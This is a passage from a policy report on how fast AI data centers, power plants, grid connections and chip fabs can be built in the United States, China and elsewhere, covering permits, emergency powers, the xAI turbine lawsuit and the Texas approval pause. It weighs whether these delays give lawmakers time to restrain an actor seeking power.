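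Epoch AI's case rests partly on adding up possible sources of power. It estimates that AI might need 100 GW in the United States by 2030, about 10 percent of the country's peak capacity. Under their announced plans, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone would make more than 200 GW of turbines by then, though for customers all over the world. Existing power plants could also generate more electricity, since utilities build enough of them to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and leave many idle at other times. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, by using less during the hours of highest demand. Epoch AI admits that nobody has tried this at such a scale.

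Holbrook and colleagues make the financial argument even more strongly, saying that a gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for its power plant in 20 days. This must be close to a best case, because if all the AI capacity that existed in late 2025 brought in that much per gigawatt, the industry would earn $3 trillion a year, many times its actual revenue. But the argument would hold even if revenue per gigawatt were much lower. An actor seeking political control might not care about revenue at all.

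Others think power is the main constraint. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for new government powers to increase supply and warns that five years is a very short time in the power sector. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers new power capacity the key technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. Like Epoch AI, it recommends on-site generation.

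The shortages of 2026 are a better objection to Epoch AI's view. Its calculation assumed that by 2026 GE Vernova would make 20 GW of turbines a year and Siemens Energy 22 GW. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the quarter it reported in July, and Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW in the year. Higher bids mostly change which buyers get those turbines first.

Buyers responded by switching to other machines. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, and most of the newcomers' business is in engines. The engine maker INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026, but expects on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells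 energy data and was an early advocate of on-site gas, so it has some interest in a high order count.

Ordering generating equipment does not guarantee power, as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows. The developer replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells after a dispute over air permits. The fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline company missed its August 2026 deadline and had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, which data centers themselves are buying in large numbers.

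Epoch AI seems right about the best-funded individual projects, since xAI's Colossus 2 reached 1 GW in at most 16 months with its own power plant. Epoch's claim is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the rented turbines and resold slots that help one company can't supply everyone. But a single favored actor is in a similar position to xAI.

### China and the United States

China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, according to an energy analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 GW in the United States that year, so China added about nine times as much.

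Wind and solar made up 83 percent of the Chinese total, and they produce well below their full capacity most of the time. To estimate how many data centers new plants could supply, Epoch AI applies rough discounts, dividing solar capacity by five and counting 80 percent of gas capacity. Discounting China's wind at the same rate as solar, and its 54 GW of new coal and gas plants at the gas rate, leaves about 114 GW. So in one year China added more usable power than Epoch AI expects American AI to need by 2030. The American total would shrink by a larger proportion, because it included very little gas and a lot of solar and batteries.

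Most of China's new electricity has other uses, including factories, cars and air conditioning. But if the Chinese government gave priority to AI, it would need only a small part of the capacity added in one year. In 2024, China added over 300 times as much coal and gas capacity as Huawei's Horinger site had for computing in August 2026. This supports Xataka's conclusion that chips limit China's AI more than electricity does.

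## Connecting to the grid and building transmission lines

Power plants and data centers connect to the grid through different procedures, one for sending electricity into the grid and the other for drawing it out. People often confuse the two because both are called interconnection and both can involve a long queue. The well-known five-year waits in the United States apply to power plants and affect data centers only indirectly, when too few new plants open to supply them.

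### How a power plant connects

In most of the United States, a new plant goes through six steps:

1. The developer files a request that gives the plant's size and location, pays a deposit, and shows that it controls at least 90 percent of the land.
2. The grid operator studies a group of requests together, called a cluster. Its engineers simulate the grid with the new plants running and look for lines and equipment that would overload.
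3. The operator divides the cost of the necessary upgrades among the plants.
4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that fixes the costs and the operating terms.
5. The owner of the grid builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant.
6. Crews test the connection, and the plant starts operating.

The third step makes each plant's costs depend on whether its neighbors withdraw. In an invented example, three plants share a $90 million upgrade. If one withdraws and the others still need the upgrade, each owes $45 million instead of $30 million. Another may then withdraw, and the operator may have to repeat the study. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), found that more than a third of withdrawals in 2024 came in the last stages of the process, though the data cover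 only a third of withdrawn projects.

### How long plants have waited

| When the plants opened | Median time from request to operation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2015 | 36 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2024 | 55 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2025 | 66 months | Interconnection.fyi |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months | Interconnection.fyi |

The last two rows come from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from the company that collects Berkeley Lab's data. Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) gives a slightly lower median for 2025, 60 months, compared with 20 in 2005. It announces a report that the consultancies Brattle and Grid Strategies wrote for this business association. The association's members want faster connections, but Berkeley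 Lab also found that the median passed five years in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

A plant that applies today could wait much less or much more time than these medians. A typical plant that opened in 2025 applied around 2020, under rules most grid operators have since replaced. In October 2026 Deepak Ramlatchan, an official at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), said the best case was now 375 days and the worst roughly two years or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). He was probably describing only the time for the studies and the agreement, because work on the grid alone can take longer.

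Growth in the number of requests can also make the typical wait look too short. Suppose half of all plants take two years and the other half take six, so a new plant waits four years on average. If developers filed 100 requests in 2020 and 400 in 2024, then 200 fast plants and 50 slow ones open in 2026. Their average wait is only 2.8 years, because the 200 slow plants requested in 2024 won't open until 2030.

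The median excludes plants that never open, so a developer who waits six years and then gives up has no effect on it. Only 13 percent of the capacity that entered American queues between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77 percent.

The medians also include delays that have little to do with the grid. The median time from signing an agreement to operating rose from 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 to 35 months for those that opened in 2024. In California, where this stage was especially slow, Rand and colleagues mostly blame causes other than the grid, such as getting permits and finding a buyer for the electricity. They had dates for only about a quarter of operating plants, so the figures for this stage are rough.

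A determined government could therefore connect a plant much faster than the 60-month median. It could move its own plant to the front of the queue, guarantee to buy the electricity, and waive permits. It would still need time to build the plant and the grid upgrades.

### Why the queue is so large

At the end of 2025, American grid connection queues held 2,061 GW of proposed power plants and storage. That is over one and a half times the combined capacity of all the country's power plants, which was about 1,320 GW a year earlier. Most of these projects will probably never open. If 13 percent of the queued capacity were built, in line with the historical rate, it would add about 270 GW.

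Grid connection requests used to be cheap, so a developer could file several, wait for the studies to show which site needed the least expensive upgrades, and drop the rest. Each speculative request lengthens the queue and makes the studies less accurate, because engineers have to plan for plants that nobody will build.

Requests to connect gas plants to the grid can far exceed what anyone could build. Gas plants accounted for 305 GW of the queue in June 2026, up 23 percent in six months. Even if every large turbine made worldwide went to these plants, factories would need about five years to make enough.

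Developers withdrew over 750 GW of proposed projects from grid connection queues in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the heaviest withdrawals partly to a new tax law and partly to two large groups of projects reaching points where developers had to commit money or leave. A shrinking queue is therefore weak evidence that plants are connecting faster.

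The queue of connection requests at PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026). PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog, and in 2026 it removed 353 old requests whose developers had not reapplied under its new rules. Another 715 projects, totaling more than 200 GW, then qualified for the first study under the new process.

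### What the reforms have changed

FERC's main reform, Order 2023, introduced the cluster studies and the land requirement described above. Grid operators used to study requests one at a time, in order of arrival. The order also requires developers to pay larger deposits and operators to pay penalties for late studies.

The best sign of progress is that developers now withdraw projects sooner. Projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024. The median fell even though PJM's purge removed hundreds of requests that were several years old.

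The fall in the wait for completed plants, from 66 to 58 months, is weaker evidence of Order 2023's effect, because a typical plant that opened in early 2026 applied in 2021, two years before FERC adopted the order. Measuring how long plants wait under the new rules will take several more years.

Some grid operators also let selected plants skip the ordinary queue. PJM ran a one-time review for up to 50 plants, Utility Dive reported. On July 31, 2026, it opened a temporary track for up to ten large requests a year, and it aims to reach an agreement in ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks* (2026). Advanced Energy United complains that fast tracks have mainly helped expensive gas and other thermal plants. Much of the usual wait is queue time, since PJM expects to do the same kind of work in ten months when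 it chooses which plants to study.

A developer can avoid some of the work by taking over another plant's right to use the grid. All three American reactor restarts under way in 2026 have used such transfers in some form. The Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, for example, is using rights from a solar plant. An actor in a hurry could take over the rights of a closed coal plant and build on its site, where the transmission lines already exist.

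Texas connects plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, doesn't make them wait for upgrades to the wider network. If a line becomes too full, ERCOT orders some plants to produce less. A bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee claims that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. Rand and colleagues found that getting from the connection request to the agreement was only about one year faster in Texas, taking an average of 23 months compared with 35 months for a comparable service elsewhere. Both could be right if Texas also saves time after the agreement, when developers elsewhere wait for grid upgrades.

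Great Britain had the same problem and changed its rules more drastically. By 2025 its queue had passed 700 GW, several times what the country expected to need, and some developers had connection dates in the late 2030s. The National Energy System Operator, which had ranked projects mainly by application date, now favors those that are ready to build and fit the government's plan for wind, solar, storage and other capacity. In December 2025 it announced a new queue with less than 300 GW of plants and storage. American operators mostly check whether a project is ready, so a ready project in the United States can still wait behind others that the grid doesn't need.

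### How a data center connects

A data center's developer usually deals with the local utility:

1. The utility studies the load. Its engineers check whether the lines and transformers can carry the extra power and whether the voltage stays stable.
2. The developer signs a contract that sets the amount of power and the date, and usually commits it to pay for some of the equipment.
3. Crews build a substation and any new lines.
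4. The utility energizes the site, which means switching on the power, often in stages as more buildings open.

There is much less public data on how long electricity customers wait for a grid connection than on how long power plants wait, partly because each utility handles its own customers. The physical work can be fairly quick at a site near high-capacity lines. At xAI's Colossus 1, crews had almost connected a second substation 11 months after work on the site began. If the new demand would overload lines far from the site, the utility may also have to rebuild those, which can take years.

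The studies also protect other customers. A large data center that suddenly switches to its backup generators can disturb the grid almost as much as a power plant failure. In November 2026, PJM proposed rules for how large computing sites must respond to brief disturbances, citing an incident on July 22 as the reason.

### The federal proceeding on large loads

States have traditionally regulated how large customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has regulated how power plants connect. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for customers above 20 megawatts (MW), according to FERC. One question was whether customers that agree to cut their power use at times could get their connection studies within 60 days.

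On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose better ones, rather than writing a national rule. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, explain that separate orders are harder for states to challenge in court and leave room for regional differences. The six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand.

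The orders apply to new customers of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines, and suggest 60 to 90 days for a study. They also call for contracts that make large customers commit money to the upgrades they need, so that other customers don't pay for a data center that never opens. Wilson and Li expect little immediate effect.

PJM proposed stricter rules that would let it cut power to large customers that don't have matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

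The six operators filed their new proposals in November. The table is based on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

| Grid operator | Main proposals for large customers |
|---|---|
| PJM (Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | One 12-month study for plants and customers together, with earlier connection for customers that can cut their use |
| SPP (central plains) | Temporary service for up to seven years, and a limit on how much of an upgrade other customers pay for |
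| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | Standard contracts for upgrade costs, with financial guarantees |
| NYISO (New York) | Separate services for customers that need power at all times and those that don't |
| CAISO (California) | Local utilities stay in charge, with a temporary flexible connection |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Customers that want guaranteed service must bring new power supply |

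The cost rules are unlikely to slow a rich company. Under SPP's proposal, other customers would pay at most $25 million toward the upgrades for one large connection. If a 1 GW data center needed $100 million of upgrades, its developer would pay the other $75 million. That is about 0.4 percent of the cost of the computers in a data center of that size, which is nearly $19 billion.

PJM wants FERC to rule on the new procedures within 120 days. It expects to open the first window for requests in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). If FERC agrees and the study takes 12 months, the first results would come in late 2028 at the earliest, and work on the grid would follow. PJM says the new process would be twice as fast as its current one. A data center that needs power in 2027 has to use the existing rules.

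### Flexible connection

Utilities build the grid for the hours of highest demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. With a flexible connection, a data center can get power sooner if it agrees to use less during the few hours when the grid is short of power.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study, estimates that the grid could take 76 GW of new data centers. The study used hourly demand on 22 large American grids to calculate how much constant new load each could add without raising its peak, assuming the data centers cut their use whenever total demand would otherwise have passed the old peak.

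| Electricity given up in a year | Equivalent time completely off | New load the grids could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW |

The middle column multiplies the percentage by the 8,760 hours in a year. In practice a data center would rarely have to switch off completely. If it cut its use by a quarter each time, 0.25 percent would allow 88 hours of cuts. It could use batteries or backup generators during those hours, or postpone work that isn't urgent.

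The study compares demand with past peaks to estimate how much generating capacity the grids could spare. It doesn't check whether local lines could carry the power to a particular site. A data center on a weak line might have to cut its use much more often, or wait for a new line anyway, so the 76 GW is closer to an upper limit for that amount of flexibility.

Grid operators are now drafting contracts for flexible service with strict terms. Customers on PJM's proposed flexible services would have to prove that they can reduce their use within five minutes. PJM would suspend their service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. One of SPP's proposed services would cut customers' grid power to zero whenever the local price rises above $25 per megawatt-hour, a level that ordinary wholesale prices often exceed. An AI company could hardly rely on that service without its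 own generators.

A government that controls the grid could also give the data center constant power and make households and factories cut their use during peak hours. This would need no new power plants, but millions of people would notice the blackouts.

### Transformers and breakers

A grid connection needs transformers and circuit breakers, which take a long time to arrive. Transformers lower the voltage of power from a high-voltage line so that a data center can use it. Circuit breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second when something goes wrong. A large transformer weighs hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build it to order. Workers wind copper around a steel core, dry the insulation in a vacuum, fill the tank with oil and test the unit.

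In 2025 Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The average wait for transformers was around 50 weeks in 2021. High-voltage circuit breakers have had similarly long waits.

As with gas turbines, most of the increase in transformer lead times must be queue time, and the older lead time is an upper limit on process time. A favored buyer could probably get a transformer within a year, or sooner by taking a nearly finished unit or a utility's spare.

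For everyone else, waiting for transformers can easily delay a project. A fast builder can bring a data center to 1 GW in about 15 months, but a transformer ordered at the start would take 29 months to arrive. Companies avoid this delay by ordering before they have a site or by choosing a site with an existing substation, as at Abilene. The United States imports about four-fifths of its large power transformers, so a regime there that lost access to foreign suppliers would have trouble expanding its grid.

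### Two long transmission lines

New long-distance lines can take longer than anything else on the grid. SunZia, a line of about 550 miles, can carry 3 GW from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers applied to the federal government in 2008 and received a first approval in 2015. The military had objected to part of the route near a missile range, and the developers later changed it. They needed a second federal approval, which came in May 2023.

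Construction began that September, with operation planned for 2026. Native American tribes and conservation groups sued in early 2024 to protect a valley in Arizona, but the work continued. On the planned schedule, the project will have taken about 18 years, with only about three spent on construction.

China's line from Changji in Xinjiang to Guquan in Anhui is about 2,000 miles long and can carry 12 GW, four times as much as SunZia. Construction began in January 2016, and the line began operating in 2019. It took slightly longer to build than SunZia but covers almost four times the distance.

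The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because the Chinese dates leave out the planning before construction, and two projects are too few to represent both countries. But both show that crews can build a very long line in three to four years when they have the route, the equipment and the money. Almost all of SunZia's other 15 years went to approvals, changes of route and the search for customers and investors.

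Few AI projects have to wait for a line like this, because distance to users matters little and their owners can build where there is already power. Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger site, produces so much coal and wind power that it sends electricity to other provinces.

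## Permits, emergency powers and opposition

Permits can delay a power line by years but a data center by only weeks. Governments can waive many permits, and some companies build without waiting for them. This weakens the claim that build times act as a buffer, because permit delays give little protection against people who can change or waive the rules.

### How much of each wait is legal time

A large American project first needs zoning approval from a town or county, and getting it can be slow. In Malta, New York, where GlobalFoundries now has a fab, a long zoning change by two town boards delayed early work on the site, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

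State agencies then decide on most air, water and waste permits. The air permit matters most for the schedule, because the Clean Air Act forbids builders to start work on a major source of pollution without one. In a 2017 White House report, the president's science advisers found that permits for large fabs take 12 to 18 months and named air permits as the main obstacle.

The federal government also reviews a project's environmental effects if it provides money or land or has to issue a permit. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes three levels of review. About 90 percent of proposals belong to categories that agencies exclude from detailed study. Others need a shorter environmental assessment, and those with significant effects need a full impact statement, which includes public comment. Full statements took an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018.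 In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for them, which agencies can extend.

A data center built with private money on private land usually needs no federal review at all.

| Project | Legal time | Does it set the pace? | Who can remove most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fab | 12–18 months | Partly, because design overlaps with it | State regulators |
| Large gas plant | Usually a year or so for the air permit | Rarely, because the turbine takes longer to arrive | State regulators |
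| Data center with its own turbines | Two weeks for the first turbine permit at Abilene | Sometimes | State and local officials |
| New reactor | Four years for the license at Vogtle | Partly | Federal nuclear regulators |
| Long transmission line | Much of the 15 years before SunZia's construction | Yes | Federal land agencies and states |

The Abilene figure comes from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The Institute for Progress estimates a ten-year delay for permitting new transmission lines and connecting power plants. Legal steps therefore take longest for the project in the table that an AI company can most easily avoid.

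### Tools that shorten the wait

| Tool | What it removes | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for subsidized fabs (2024) | Legal time | Chipmakers that had already started building |
| Order on data center permits (2025) | Legal time | Very large projects |
| Leases of federal land | Legal time for zoning | Developers that the government selects |
| Emergency orders for power plants | Legal time, and possibly queue time | Customers of the grid that needs the power |
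| Priority orders to factories | Queue time | Buyers that the government names |

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers $39 billion to build in the United States, but accepting the money would have subjected their projects to federal review. In October 2024 Congress exempted from that review subsidized fabs that started construction by the end of the year, along with some that received smaller subsidies. The exempt fabs still needed state air permits.

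In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. He also told them to exclude more projects from detailed review, and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger that review. But a presidential order can't override a state air permit or a county's zoning, and these are the approvals most data centers need.

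The Energy Department also offered sites on its own land, including parts of Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government there. But a lease is a federal decision, so it can trigger the environmental review that a developer on private land avoids.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can use the Federal Power Act to order a power plant to keep running, as happened at the Campbell coal plant, or to order a temporary connection to the grid. A plant that follows such an order is not liable for breaking environmental rules. An order that conflicts with those rules lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. The law was meant for wars and power shortages. A government that called AI capacity an emergency could try to use it to connect a favored data center, though the developer would still have to build the substation.

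The Defense Production Act lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others when parts are scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this could go wrong in such a fast-moving industry, and they prefer policies that increase supply. But the Act could cut years from a favored actor's wait for a gas turbine or transformer. It works much less well on factories abroad, so it would not give the government first claim on ASML's machines.

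Nearly all of these powers belong to the executive branch. A president who wanted AI capacity for political control would already have them, and opponents would have to go to court or persuade Congress to take them away.

### China and the United Arab Emirates

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, for ten countries, how long a large AI data center takes to start operating after approval. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Germany is slowest at 42.

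These numbers mostly exclude the time spent getting permits, because the count starts only when a project has its major permits and has confirmed its power supply. They include the wait for a grid connection, which explains much of Germany's delay. CSIS says Germany approves even its largest infrastructure projects within two years, so a country can issue permits fairly quickly and still be slow to deliver power.

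In the comparison, the United Arab Emirates, a Gulf monarchy, finishes an approved project only about two months sooner than the United States. The American figure assumes a favorable state such as Texas. The Emirati figure leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, which the paper's scenarios assume would add six months to a year. The Emirates could still save more time before approval, because a ruler who wants a project doesn't have to win over a county board.

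The paper doesn't estimate times for China. Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental impact report, but that excludes the time needed to write the report, so the limit isn't comparable to the American average of 4.5 years. The Changji–Guquan power line is better evidence that China can build faster when national leaders want a project.

China's legal advantage is probably largest for power lines and reactors. It is much smaller for data centers, because the fastest American builders already get permits in weeks or start building without them.

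### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's two data centers near Memphis are a good test of whether regulators and courts can act before a site has power. At Colossus 1, the company started running gas turbines in the summer of 2024 without an air permit. It relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays less than a year. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, ten months after 100,000 chips were running.

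For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency wrote that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state allowed them to run for 12 months on this basis and later added five more. The regulator therefore approved the turbines before their power was in use.

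The company installed the turbines between August and December 2025, and the data center started operating in October. On February 13, 2026, lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. The complaint published by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, is dated April 14, exactly 60 days later, which is the minimum notice the Clean Air Act generally requires.

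By then the site had at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the pollution while the case continued. Its lawyers said in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) that xAI had added more turbines without permits.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the suit threatened national security because the data center supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW by that month. In July it had 59 turbines, and in August the company promised to replace the unpermitted ones with a larger, permitted plant, which Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center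 pollution* says could take at least another year. (SpaceX now owns xAI.)

The judge, Debra Brown, rejected the Justice Department's request in October. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. She had yet to rule on the injunction.

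The plaintiffs won every reported ruling in October, but the turbines kept running. Colossus 2 had been operating for six months when the NAACP sued and for a year when the court ruled on xAI's defense. One government had also helped the company by accepting the exemption, and another by trying to end the lawsuit.

Breaking the rules and paying the maximum fine can be cheaper than waiting for a permit. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted each of 27 turbines separately, the total would be $1.2 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW data center $543 million over its lifetime. At that rate, waiting a year for 495 MW would cost about $2.7 billion. An injunction is a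 much greater threat than a fine because it would turn off the power.

### The Texas pause

Officials can also move quickly to stop construction. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid and paused approvals until it was complete. More than 1,800 projects were seeking connections (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). They had requested 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand was 91 GW.

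The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first joint study of projects of 75 MW or more and said it would not let new data centers switch on until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. But an ERCOT official said in ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* that ERCOT had already planned to check these projects, and that the order mainly moved the checks to the start of the process. State regulators later let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

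The pause probably had two large exemptions. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says it might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or data centers that use only on-site power. A builder in a hurry would want on-site power anyway, so the pause was least likely to delay the fastest projects.

On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits for data centers. Within days the state's environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers, according to two advocacy groups cited in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). The governor's office said the agency had approved no permits. The groups also found that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits and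 shut down its automated filing system, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Scripps News).

Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed new rules. The environmental agency still resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after an eight-week pause and before ERCOT published its findings. Kern, citing Politico, reports that the first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

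By early December, only six of more than 400 projects had said they were willing to publish their individual answers to the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish on December 10, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

Abbott's order shows that a single official can interrupt hundreds of projects in a day, without a new law and under pressure from voters in both parties. It affected projects already under way much less. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene started running around November 1, three months into the pause. Anyone who controlled the governor's office could also have ended the pause as easily as Abbott began it.

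### Local opposition

Most opposition is local. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security company 10a Labs. In the following three months, by the same count, it blocked or delayed another $98 billion.

The totals probably overstate how much computing capacity the country lost. They use the announced value of each project, and some announced projects would never have opened. A developer who loses in one county can also try another. For scale, Phillips-Robins and colleagues say America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

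Local opponents can still delay a particular project by a year or more, and a company that needs many sites can't avoid opposition at all of them. Opponents have less influence over a government that builds on military land or takes over an existing data center. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect.

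### Build times and lawmaking times

The buffer claim assumes that lawmakers can respond during construction. The table compares some earlier build times with how long several laws and rulings took.

| Event | Type | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks to the signing of the USA PATRIOT Act | Law | 1.5 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, on large grid customers, from filing to signature | Law | About 4 |
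| Colossus 1, from first work to 100,000 chips | Build | 4 |
| NAACP lawsuit, from filing to the October 30 ruling | Court | 6.5 |
| Colossus 2, from land clearing to 1 GW | Build | 15–16 |
| CHIPS Act, from the first bill to signature | Law | 26 |
| Fab in Taiwan, from decision to first volume output | Build | About 27 |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab, from announcement to volume output | Build | 48–60 |
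| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Law | 63 |
| Large gas plant for an ordinary buyer | Build | 72–84 |

The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models, long enough for a company to build the Colossus 2 data center four times in succession. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

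The 63-month figure somewhat overstates how slowly Europe responded, because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives 44 months, which is still longer than an experienced company takes to build a fab in Taiwan.

Legislatures can move much faster when they want to. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in about four months, although its legislature normally meets only from January to May or June in odd-numbered years. If a problem appears just after a session ends, legislators must wait about 19 months for the next one unless the governor calls a special session, which is little help if the governor is the problem.

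Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in only six weeks, but the law expanded the government's surveillance powers. Emergency laws often give the executive more authority, so we can't judge from speed alone whether a legislature would restrain someone who was seizing control.

A new fab or large power plant takes long enough to build that a working legislature has time to respond. The legislature would have too little time to respond to a data center with chips and on-site power unless it already treated the project as an emergency. In both cases, somebody has to recognize the danger early. Satellite images can show that a company is building a data center, but not that its owner plans to misuse it.

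### Using the supply chain on purpose

Some researchers want to impose physical limits on AI deliberately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted an international treaty to halt its development. The draft's notes on chip production, published on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They estimate that only two or three plants can make processors with the 5nm process that most AI chips use. Inspectors would track memory and processors from production through packaging and server assembly, and would also monitor the supply of EUV machines.

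The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Member countries could normally buy AI chips from each other, since chips last only a few years. The draft doesn't presume that they could buy the machines that make chips, because a country could otherwise join, build its own supply chain and then leave. Members could not sell chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty. The notes suggest banning all production of new AI chips if monitoring fails.

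The other half of the problem is checking how the chips are used. In a 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that countries can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data center computing. They think about five years of serious work could change this. One of their schemes is to put verification hardware in data centers and build a shared facility to check records without revealing secrets. They expect rules for AI weapons to remain much harder to verify, because armies won't let rivals inspect the weapons.

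Such a system would itself concentrate some power, because it would give the governments that run it more influence over who may own and use AI chips. It could stop a company or a small country from building in secret, but a powerful member that broke the agreement would be harder to stop, because it would still have its existing chips and the other members would have to be willing to confront it.

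The main objection is that controls on new chips become weaker as software improves. The Institute for Progress estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued for the five years that verification might take, a training run that now needs 100,000 H100s would need about 400. The rate is uncertain and may not last, but even a much slower one would let existing chips do far more than they can today. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a chip factory.

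## Adding up the waits for a new build

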